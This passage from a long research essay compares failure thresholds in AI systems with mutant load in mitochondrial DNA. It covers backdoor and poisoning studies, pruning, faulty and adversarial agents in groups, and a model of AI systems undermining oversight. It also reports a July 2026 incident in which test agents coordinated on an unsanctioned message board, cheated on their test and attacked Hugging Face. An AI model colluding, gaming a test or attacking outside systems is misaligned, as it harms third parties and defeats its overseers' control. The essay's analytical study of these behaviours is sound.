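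Each setting had only two runs. The trigger was also an instruction to be malicious, which might encourage bad answers by itself. But a meaningless tag worked nearly as well in runs with 6,000 bad examples, where the rates were 39–44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

This account also fits two earlier results. In Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code models, the coding format was a broad trigger. In OpenAI's mixtures, where the curve started flat, good and bad answers could compete.

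The division isn't perfect. Prompts that ask for unsafe images act a little like a trigger, since unsafe training images come with captions that describe them. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr (2023) in which a model failed to learn a triggered behaviour when less than about 5% of the human preference data was bad. That experiment used a different kind of training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Whether clean data competes with the bad data is therefore a good first guess at whether the share will matter, but it won't always be right.

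The training method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same examples, the rate was 0.3%. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trained weights may not be the only cause. Training all the weights on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 19%, so full training offers no general protection. Both insecure-code runs had the same number of examples and a harmful share of 100%, so neither could have been used to predict the difference.

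### The same question in mitochondrial disease

Geneticists similarly debate whether a cell fails because too large a share of its mtDNA is mutant or because it has too few normal copies. If the total number of copies is fixed, both explanations predict the same result, just as the share and number of bad examples rise together in a training set of fixed size. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to compare cells with different totals.

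Whether the share of mutant mtDNA or the absolute amount of normal mtDNA matters more seems to depend on the mutation. Chinnery cites work by Durham and colleagues in which the absolute amount of normal mtDNA appeared to determine whether a cell had a defect. For other mutations, such as the tRNA mutation that Boulet and colleagues studied, only a very high mutant load has an effect. *Failed upregulation of TFAM protein and mitochondrial DNA in oxidatively deficient fibers* (2016) combines the two ideas: a defect appears above a critical load, and a shortage of normal copies makes it worse. *Wild-Type Mitochondrial DNA Copy Number in Urinary Cells as a Useful Marker* (2013) proposes using the number of normal copies as a sign of how severe a patient's disease is.

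Deficient muscle fibres often have more mtDNA than healthy ones, but this doesn't show whether they fail because of their mutant share or because they have too few normal copies. In *Expanding the landscape of tRNA pathogenic variants in mitochondrial DNA* (2026), deficient fibres had more mtDNA in most patients, but over 95% of it was mutant. If a fibre with a 95% load doubles its total mtDNA, it still has only a tenth of the usual number of normal copies, so both explanations predict that it will fail. The 80% Pearson cybrid was more informative because it respired poorly despite having about as many normal copies as a working 60% clone.

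Raising the total without changing the load would be a more direct test. Researchers can do this in mice by increasing TFAM, a protein that binds mtDNA and helps control how many copies a cell has. In *Tissue-specific responses to TFAM and mtDNA copy number manipulation* (2025), more TFAM helped some tissues of prematurely ageing mice and harmed others. These mice accumulate many different mutations, so the result does not give a threshold for any one of them. Large amounts of TFAM can also suppress the use of mitochondrial genes (*High levels of TFAM repress mammalian mitochondrial DNA transcription in vivo*, 2021), so a tissue that gets no better might have enough normal copies but be unable to use them.

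The resemblance to AI is limited. A backdoor depends on the number of bad examples, whereas a cell's health depends on the number of good copies for some mutations and on the mutant load for others. Normal mtDNA supplies something the cell needs, so more of it should help unless the cell cannot use it. Clean training examples supply information, which in Clarke and colleagues' experiments helped the model connect a trait with its trigger.

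## Experiments that remove parts of a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running list of numbers and adds its output to it. Pruning removes layers or smaller parts from a trained model, usually to reduce the computation needed to run it. It directly tests the model's spare capacity, because the remaining parts keep their weights and have to produce the answer without the missing ones. In the fine-tuning experiments, harmful data changed the weights but left every part in place.

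Pruning resembles the experiments that poison mitochondria with cyanide, with one important difference. A simple metabolic chain stops if one enzyme is completely missing, but a model can lose a whole layer because the running list passes straight across the gap. If x₀ is the list at the start and each f is what one layer adds, the list after L layers is

x_L = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

Removing a layer deletes one term from the total and changes the later terms, because the layers after it now receive a different input. If the deleted term is small compared with the total, the damage should be small too.

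### Where accuracy collapses

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. To remove a given number of layers, they searched for the block of that length whose output was most similar to its input, cut it out and connected the layers on either side. They tested each pruned model before and after "healing", a short period of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

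On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell sharply to about 25%, the score from guessing among four options. The drop occurred when 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly.

These figures are close to a best case, because Gromov and colleagues searched for the most expendable block each time. They usually found it among the deeper layers, which are nearer the output. When they skipped the search and removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, sparing only the last one, accuracy without healing fell towards chance much sooner. A fault that struck layers at random would probably also do more harm than removing the blocks they selected.

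### What happened to the prediction error

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of ordinary text. It is a finer measure than an exam score because it depends on the probability the model assigned to the right word, not just on whether that word ranked first.

In healed models, which had received some repair, the loss (prediction error) rose slowly and roughly in a straight line as layers were removed, with no jump where exam accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Without healing, the loss began to rise fairly sharply at about the point where accuracy collapsed.

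Scoring explains part of the difference, since an exam answer changes only when a wrong option scores higher than the right one. But HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also has four options. Llama-2-70B's scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began to fall as soon as the group removed any layers. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers hold most of the knowledge needed for MMLU, while the deeper ones matter more for reasoning. Someone who tested only MMLU could have concluded that nearly half the layers were unnecessary.

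Serious damage can also have little effect on the loss. Just past the threshold, a healed model predicts web text almost as well as before but can no longer pass the exam. This is probably because few words in ordinary text depend on the knowledge or skill the exam requires.

### How a model settles on an answer

In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for the cause of the collapse. At every layer, they converted the running list into scores for the answer options, which a model normally does only after its last layer. They then calculated the decision margin, the score of the right option minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong option, averaged over many questions.

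In the intact models, the margin was negative in the early layers and abruptly became positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The group then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one that changed the running list least. They removed layers after the crossing point first. The margin could shrink during these removals, but it stayed positive and accuracy held. When they began removing layers before the crossing point, the margin stayed negative through to the output and accuracy collapsed.

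A negative margin at the output means wrong answers almost by definition, so that part of the account explains little. The more useful finding is that the crossing point in the intact model predicts how much pruning the model can withstand. A later crossing goes with a lower threshold, with a correlation of −0.96. But the data come from several tasks on only three models, two of which cross at nearly the same layer, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

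Fine-tuning increased the margin in Llama3-8B after 12 layers were removed, but did not make it positive after 13 or 14 were removed. Few of the cell experiments measured points this close together on either side of a threshold.

The shrinking margin fits the hypothesis of a hidden defect, because an internal measurement worsens while the answers stay right. But an auditor who relied on average internal numbers could have judged a badly damaged model fairly healthy. When half of Llama3-8B's layers were gone and its accuracy had collapsed, its averages at the last remaining layer still looked most like those at layer 24 of the intact model. The damage showed only in the numbers at the position where the model gives its answer, which looked like those at layer 9.

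### Damage from either end

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Hamiltonian-Inspired Local-Operator Ansatz for Slimming Large Language Models*, degraded layers instead of removing them, by replacing the large grids of weights in each layer with compact approximations, which they then retrained. Starting at the output end, they could approximate 11 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B and 17 of the 32 in LLaMA2-7B before MMLU accuracy fell by more than three percentage points. Approximating one or two more layers caused a large drop in accuracy, in some cases almost to chance.

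Degrading layers from the input end of LLaMA2-7B made accuracy fall immediately and keep falling. The same number of degraded layers can therefore produce either a threshold or a steady decline, depending on which layers they are. Mutant load has no equivalent, because a cell's mtDNA copies are not arranged in a sequence of steps.

How badly each layer was damaged mattered surprisingly little. In Qwen3-8B, the limit stayed at 11 layers whether the approximations kept about half of the weights in each grid or less than 2%. If layers behaved like enzymes in a simple chain, the model should have tolerated more damaged layers when the damage was mild. Retraining may have evened out the difference.

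Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the layers' internal numbers were to one another, and how far this pattern of similarity drifted from the original model's. In LLaMA2-7B, the drift grew by about 0.006 per replaced layer up to the limit and by about 0.016 per layer after it. The hypothesis predicts steady internal change while accuracy stays flat, but replacing any layer changes the internal numbers, so the drift alone does not demonstrate harm. The models' uncertainty gave no such early sign, because their probabilities stayed concentrated on a few answer options up to the limit, then spread out abruptly as accuracy fell.

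### Explanations and confidence

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* tests whether other qualities deteriorate before accuracy does. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention from up to 16 layers in each of five models and tested them on eight datasets. Attention is the half of a layer that carries information between words. The other half, the feed-forward part, processes each word separately, and removing it does much more damage. The paper cites work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which Mistral's MMLU accuracy stayed above 60% without 12 of its attention parts but fell below 30% without four of its feed-forward parts.

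One of the qualities was calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The other was the faithfulness of explanations, or whether the words marked as important in an explanation are the ones the model relied on. To test faithfulness, the group deleted the marked words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A small fall suggests that the model relied on other words.

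The table gives results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. Confidence runs from 0 to 1.

| Attention parts removed | Llama-2 7B, accuracy | Llama-2 7B, fall in confidence | Llama-3 8B, accuracy | Llama-3 8B, fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0.28 | 82.1% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 0.27 | 82.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 77.9% | 0.29 | 82.2% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 0.11 | 82.3% | 0.34 |
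| 12 | 74.7% | 0.08 | 80.0% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 64.6% | 0.00 | 80.7% | 0.37 |

Removing eight parts of Llama-2 made its explanations much less faithful, while the change in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, so the drop in faithfulness was an early warning. In Llama-3, the drop was a false alarm, because faithfulness fell sharply after one part was removed and had mostly recovered when four were gone.

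Tropeano and colleagues found that faithfulness fell in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, but it improved for the Qwen models on sentiment analysis tasks. On the three multiple-choice datasets, faithfulness never fluctuated independently of accuracy. Faithfulness and calibration also overlap, since both depend on the model's confidence. They sometimes change before accuracy does, but not reliably enough to serve as a general warning.

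### Self-repair

Removing one part at a time can make that part look less important than it is, because later parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a model with 7 billion weights 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

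In most cases, removing a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The score should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on the missing one. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that added 1 point to the score would appear to add only about 0.3.

Suppose two layers each add 1 point, and if one is removed, the other can make up 70% of its contribution. Removing either one lowers the total by 0.3 points, but removing both lowers it by 2. Such damage could build up with little visible effect until the backups were gone too, which would produce a threshold. The pruning studies did not measure self-repair, so it is unclear how much of the flat stretches in their results self-repair explains.

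A model can sometimes partly make up for a removed part without another part taking over its work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention part, and found self-repair in several families of models. Some of the self-repair came from a routine step that rescales the running list to a standard size. If a head pushed the list in the same direction as the other parts, removing it makes the list smaller, and rescaling amplifies what is left. For example, if the head contributed 2 points of a score of 10 and rescaling amplifies the remaining 8 points by 5%, the score falls to 8.4, a drop of 1.6 points instead of 2. By a rough estimate, this step offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution.

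Certain neurons also normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, so they have less to cancel when that head is removed. If they usually cancel 0.7 of every point the head adds, its net contribution is only 0.3, and removing it loses only that 0.3.

This kind of cancelling is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution, so it should shrink when that contribution is missing. However, the paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first noticed self-repair, so it cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

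Self-repair is also erratic. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a head improved the prediction. Because self-repair happens at once and without changing the weights, it resembles the shift of control between enzymes in a damaged pathway more than a cell's slower changes in gene expression.

### A single weight can be enough

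At the other extreme, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that removing one weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by zeroing the weights that Yu's group had identified. They tested the models on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

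| Model | Weights set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

Removing just one of Mistral-7B's about 7 billion weights lowered its score on this test to the level of random guessing. By contrast, a cell would not fail because one of its thousands of mtDNA copies was defective.

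OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy, but its perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and is in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The damaged model could barely predict text but still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, so a multiple-choice test would have badly understated the damage.

Subramanian and colleagues also set the two largest weights to zero in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had found their critical weights by looking for unusually large activations, the values a model computes as it runs. The five models may therefore have critical weights that choosing by size missed.

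Importance can be just as concentrated in larger parts of a model. Some models divide each layer's work among many small networks called experts and use only a few for each word. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal.

### Comparison with the mtDNA threshold

On at least some tests, the performance of pruned models also stays flat and then collapses as more is removed. The threshold varies between models, much as it varies between mutations. The effect of pruning also depends on the task, much as a mutation can harm one tissue and spare another. The same pruned version of Llama-2-70B can be nearly normal on MMLU but impaired in mathematics. Some internal readings change before accuracy does, although others don't reflect the damage at all.

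The main difference is that a model's parts, unlike mtDNA copies, are not interchangeable. Removing 50% of a model can be harmless on one exam if the removed parts are well-chosen deep layers, while removing one weight out of 7 billion can ruin the model. Losing a layer or weight is therefore more like a mutation that disables a particular gene in every copy than like having a few mutant copies among many. The 45–55% for Llama-2 is not directly comparable to a mutant load of 80%, even though both are percentages of defective parts.

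## Groups of agents in which some are faulty

A faulty agent in a group of interchangeable ones is the closest AI counterpart to a mutant copy of mtDNA. Working agents can outvote faulty ones or copy their errors, so the same share of faulty agents can do very different amounts of damage.

### A vote among nine agents

Suppose that nine agents vote on a question, and the group is right only if at least five of them are. Each sound agent is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Faulty agents always give the same wrong answer. With k faulty agents, the group needs five right answers from the n = 9 − k sound ones:

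P(group is right) = Σ C(n, j) × 0.9^j × 0.1^(n − j), summed from j = 5 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of n. The table's last column is for sound agents that share half their mistakes, which the next part explains.

| Faulty agents | Individual answers that are right | Group is right, independent mistakes | Group is right, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
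| 1 | 80% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 70% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Each faulty agent lowers the share of correct individual answers by 10 percentage points, but the group's accuracy hardly changes until there are three. The hypothesis of a hidden defect predicts this pattern. A group with one faulty agent would answer all 100 questions on a test correctly about 60% of the time.

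The collapse happens because the faulty agents vote together against the sound ones. If the faulty agents gave no answer and the majority of the remaining votes decided, the group would still be right 99.1% of the time with four faulty agents and 90% with eight. This case is closer to the simple models of a cell, in which mutant copies contribute nothing. Scattered mistakes also do little harm. If every wrong answer were different and the most common answer won, a group with five faulty agents would be right 99.6% of the time.

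### When sound agents make the same mistakes

Voting corrects mistakes only if the agents make them on different questions. In the last column of the table, all sound agents give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and err independently on the rest, with each agent's overall accuracy kept at 90%. With no faulty agents, the group is then wrong on one question in 20, compared with about one in 1,100 when all their errors are independent. If the sound agents shared all their mistakes, the group would be right 90% of the time, no better than one agent.

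Shared mistakes also make a few faulty agents harder to notice. Two faulty agents lower the group's accuracy by 0.4 points in the last column, compared with 2.5 points when mistakes are independent. They can still do a lot of harm on difficult questions, which a test made up mostly of easy questions would miss. When a sound agent is right only 60% of the time, a group of nine sound agents is right 73% of the time, and replacing two of them with faulty ones reduces this to 42%.

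Real models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

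A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) converts the average correlation between voters, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item in the whole test. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

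A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups with other groups of similar ability and found that the varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

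### Agreement without a trusted counter

The vote needs a trustworthy counter. Without one, the agents have to agree by exchanging messages, and a faulty agent can tell different agents different things, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that a group with m faulty members needs at least 3m + 1 members in all to guarantee agreement through unsigned messages, so more than two-thirds must be sound. Nine agents can therefore tolerate only two faulty ones, whereas a counted vote could in principle outvote four.

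Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals cannot cope with one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare what they received. Suppose the first lieutenant received "attack" but hears from the second that the order was "retreat". If the second is lying, the first must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, the two loyal lieutenants would act differently if each obeyed. The first lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart.

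Unforgeable signatures remove this ambiguity because they let a lieutenant prove what the commander ordered. With these signatures, the problem is solvable if at least two generals are loyal, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's notes on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*.

The two-thirds rule limits what any procedure can guarantee against the worst possible faulty member. It does not predict that a group will work well until a third of its members are faulty and then break down. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that groups of language models failed well below the limit. Each sound agent in the game started with a random number between 0 and 50, and all the sound agents had to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. The game stopped early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop.

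Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the instructions that faulty agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight sound ones. A single faulty agent made the success rate collapse, although the classical limit allows three. The faulty agents mostly kept the group from agreeing at all, which is easy to notice, and rarely led it to a wrong number. Part of the effect comes from the stopping rule. With one faulty agent voting to continue, six of the eight sound agents have to vote to stop, and with four, all eight do. Each setting had only 25 games, too few to show the exact shape of the decline.

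### One faulty agent in a working team

Most teams of agents divide up a job instead of voting on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, which they tested on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. The damage depended on who reported to whom:

- **Linear teams**, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7% of their performance.
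- **Flat teams**, in which all agents talk to each other, lost 10.5%.
- **Hierarchical teams**, in which one agent oversees others that discuss the task, lost 5.5%.

The share of faulty agents does not explain this order. The two linear systems had three and five agents, so a third or a fifth of the team was faulty. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so half of the team was faulty. A more likely explanation is that a supervisor in a hierarchy sees several versions of the same work, while in a chain the agent that made the error may be the only one that did that step. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one linear and one flat system did only programming, where faulty agents reduced performance the most (by 22.6% on average, compared with 4.7% for translation).

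Adding errors sometimes improved performance. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of wrong lines in a faulty message from 40% to 60%, three systems did better because the errors became obvious enough for other agents to ask for corrections. In some cases, a team did better with a planted error than without one, because the other agents found existing mistakes while fixing it.

Checking can recover most of the performance lost to a faulty agent. One programming team with a linear structure scored 76.2 without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one. Its score rose to 75.0 when the agents were told to challenge each other's work and an inspector was added to correct messages. The faulty agent was still on the team, but the score had recovered so much that a test of the final code would hardly have revealed it.

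In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept the same mix of agents and changed how they used each other's answers. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. Under an existing method, agents gave more weight to answers given with high confidence, and the adversary always claimed complete certainty. In a network that connected all the agents, the strong agents' accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. Under Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent graded the answers it received and dropped the worst, and accuracy went from 83% to 82%.

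The common-sense test had only 30 questions, but the gap is far too large to be noise. On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents fell from 81% to 50% under the older method and to 78% under the new one. One adversary in seven can therefore do almost no damage or severe damage, depending on how the agents combine their answers, so the percentage of faulty agents is of little use unless that rule is also given.

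### Stubborn minorities

Agents that follow the majority can tip a whole group from one opinion to another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a game played by random pairs of agents. Each agent chose one of two letters, and both earned points if they matched. Agents remembered their last few rounds. Once everyone used the same letter, the researchers added a committed minority that always used the other one.

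When the minority was large enough, the whole group switched to the minority's letter. Below that threshold, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters. The threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for one letter in Llama-3-70B to 67% (16 agents in 24) in Llama-2-70b. In Llama-3.1-70B, groups abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment that found a threshold of 25% in people, and theoretical models in which it is between 10% and 40%.

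Much of the variation arose because groups tended to converge on a particular one of the two letters, even though agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose both about equally often. Overturning the preferred letter took a larger minority than overturning the other. For most models, the critical size also depends on the 30-round limit, and a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, give a formula for when tipping is possible. They showed agents a list of the others' opinions and asked which of two opinions they supported. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A). The probability that an agent chooses A is

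P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own preference for A. If β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, the group has two stable states and can stay in the one it would not normally choose. The formula gives the ratio of stubborn B supporters to ordinary agents at which a group that supports A tips to B. With β at 2, that ratio is 0.19 if the agents have no preference, 0.28 if they lean slightly towards A (h = 0.1) and 0.11 if they lean slightly towards B. Even in this simple model, a small difference in preference more than doubles the threshold.

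The formula predicted the measured tipping points well across nine models. Some groups tipped with fewer than 10% stubborn agents, while others never tipped permanently. In one experiment with 50 ordinary agents, 35 stubborn ones changed the group's opinion on how to classify gender, and the change lasted after they had left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Groups that tip permanently also have a different threshold in each direction, which was raised earlier as a possibility for cells whose mutant load falls again. These agents had only a list of opinions and no evidence to weigh, so agents with a real task may tip less easily than the results suggest.

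*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found a gradual change in agents that were given evidence. Twelve agents decided whether to escalate a security alert for human review or dismiss it, and earned points for matching a partner. Some stubborn agents always dismissed it. With two, four and five stubborn agents, the others dismissed a borderline alert 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5% of the time, an almost linear rise of about 2.6 percentage points for each added agent. In other runs, average behaviour returned towards its original level after the researchers removed or replaced the stubborn agents.

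The two studies can both be right. Suppose that when support for an option rises by 1 point among its peers, an agent becomes *a* points more likely to choose it. If *a* stays below 1, each round of influence is weaker than the one before. The total effect of a push is then 1/(1 − *a*) times its direct effect. This total can be large, but the change is gradual and reversible. If *a* exceeds 1 over some range, each round can be stronger than the last and the group can tip. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the highest value of *a* is β. Magistrali and Shani estimated that *a* was at most 0.904 in their groups, although the uncertainty range includes values above 1. They tested one small model at a few minority sizes and leave open whether a critical minority exists.

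Their study also shows how a gradual change can look like a threshold. They counted a group as "captured" when at least 75% of its honest agents chose dismissal for three rounds in a row. A group that averages 68% dismissal among its honest agents can meet that criterion by chance, so the number of captures may rise steeply while average behaviour changes slowly.

Tests of single agents did not predict how groups behaved. A lone agent dismissed two nearly identical alerts 39% and 34% of the time. In groups without stubborn agents, the order reversed and the gap grew to 28 points. Magistrali and Shani predicted the response to stubborn agents from records of how honest agents had reacted to each other beforehand, and their forecasts of the three averages above were accurate to within 1 point.

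A theoretical model from the research organisation EleutherAI extends the idea to AI systems that help to build their successors. Some of their work is cooperative, some undermines human oversight, and each kind tends to produce more of itself. Under the central assumptions, the share that undermines oversight settles at about 25%. Failure is usually smooth in this model, and observed misbehaviour rises with actual misbehaviour, but understates it because supervision is weakened too. EleutherAI treats a 10% share as high risk, a threshold it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

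### The incident of July 2026

The largest observed case comes from outside these controlled experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

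About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but these were at most a few per cent of all the agents in the test. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Many realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

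These numbers show that participation can become nearly universal among agents in contact, but not that the group passed a tipping point. Copies of the same models, many of them stuck on tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, might have made the same choice for the same reasons, just as sound agents make the same mistakes in a vote. The agents on the board were also not a random sample, since many had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

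A sudden rise over time does not imply a threshold either. If every participant recruited one more each hour, a single agent would become 512 in nine hours, and half of them would have joined in the last hour, even though the process has no critical number. In July, new batches of agents and news of the attack's progress also arrived while participation was rising, so their effects are hard to separate.

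The message board was an earlier sign of trouble than the attack. Within hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, but the attack did not dominate the board until 11 July. Similarly, a defect can show up in an internal reading before it affects the output, although here the early sign was already serious misconduct. The counts are approximate because METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents and lacked records of a small part of the activity.

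To find a tipping point, researchers would have to repeat such a test many times in a closed environment, varying the number of agents instructed to start an attack. If few other agents joined 10 instigators but nearly all joined 20, that would be good evidence of a tipping point. The July incident shows what happened with only one number of instigators, and nobody had set that number.

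## What a test must do to find a partial failure

A test score can stay flat for three reasons even though the share of defects is rising. The system may compensate for the defects, so its output doesn't change under those conditions. The tester then has to remove the compensation or measure something inside the system. The scoring rule may hide a change in the output, and scoring the same answers differently will reveal it. Or the test may have too few questions to detect the change, and the tester has to ask more.

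Rescoring old answers takes almost no work, so it makes sense to try that first. If a finer score and a much larger sample also show no change, either the system is compensating for a defect or it has no defect in anything these questions test.

### Jumps that come from the score

The best-known dispute about scoring concerns improvement, not damage. Researchers had reported that some abilities appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent,

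accuracy = p^L

As per-token accuracy p rises smoothly, accuracy on long answers stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens in an answer of L tokens, L(1 − p), falls linearly with p. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by roughly that count, the jump became a steady improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. Testing with more arithmetic questions also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance.

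The same arithmetic applies to damage. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, a model with 99% reliability per step completes 82% of tasks, and one with 95% completes 36%. A drop of four percentage points in reliability per step therefore lowers task completion by 46 points. The collapse looks sudden, but this sensitivity also makes long tasks useful for detecting small faults.

Allowing several tries has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets five independent tries and passes if any of them succeeds. If its success rate per try falls from 95% to 50%, its score falls from nearly 100% to 97%, which could be mistaken for noise on a 100-question test. If all five tries had to succeed, the score would fall from 77% to 3%. The right score to use depends on how the model is used. The extra tries do compensate for the fault if the user can recognise a good answer among the five, but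 a user who gets only one answer has a model that fails half the time. A tester who saves the result of every try can report both scores.

Critics have replied that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models. On MMLU and three other tests, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the probability of the right answer, a continuous score, showed the same bend. But the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), which is also continuous, was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task, so this evidence is not decisive.

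A smooth score can also measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

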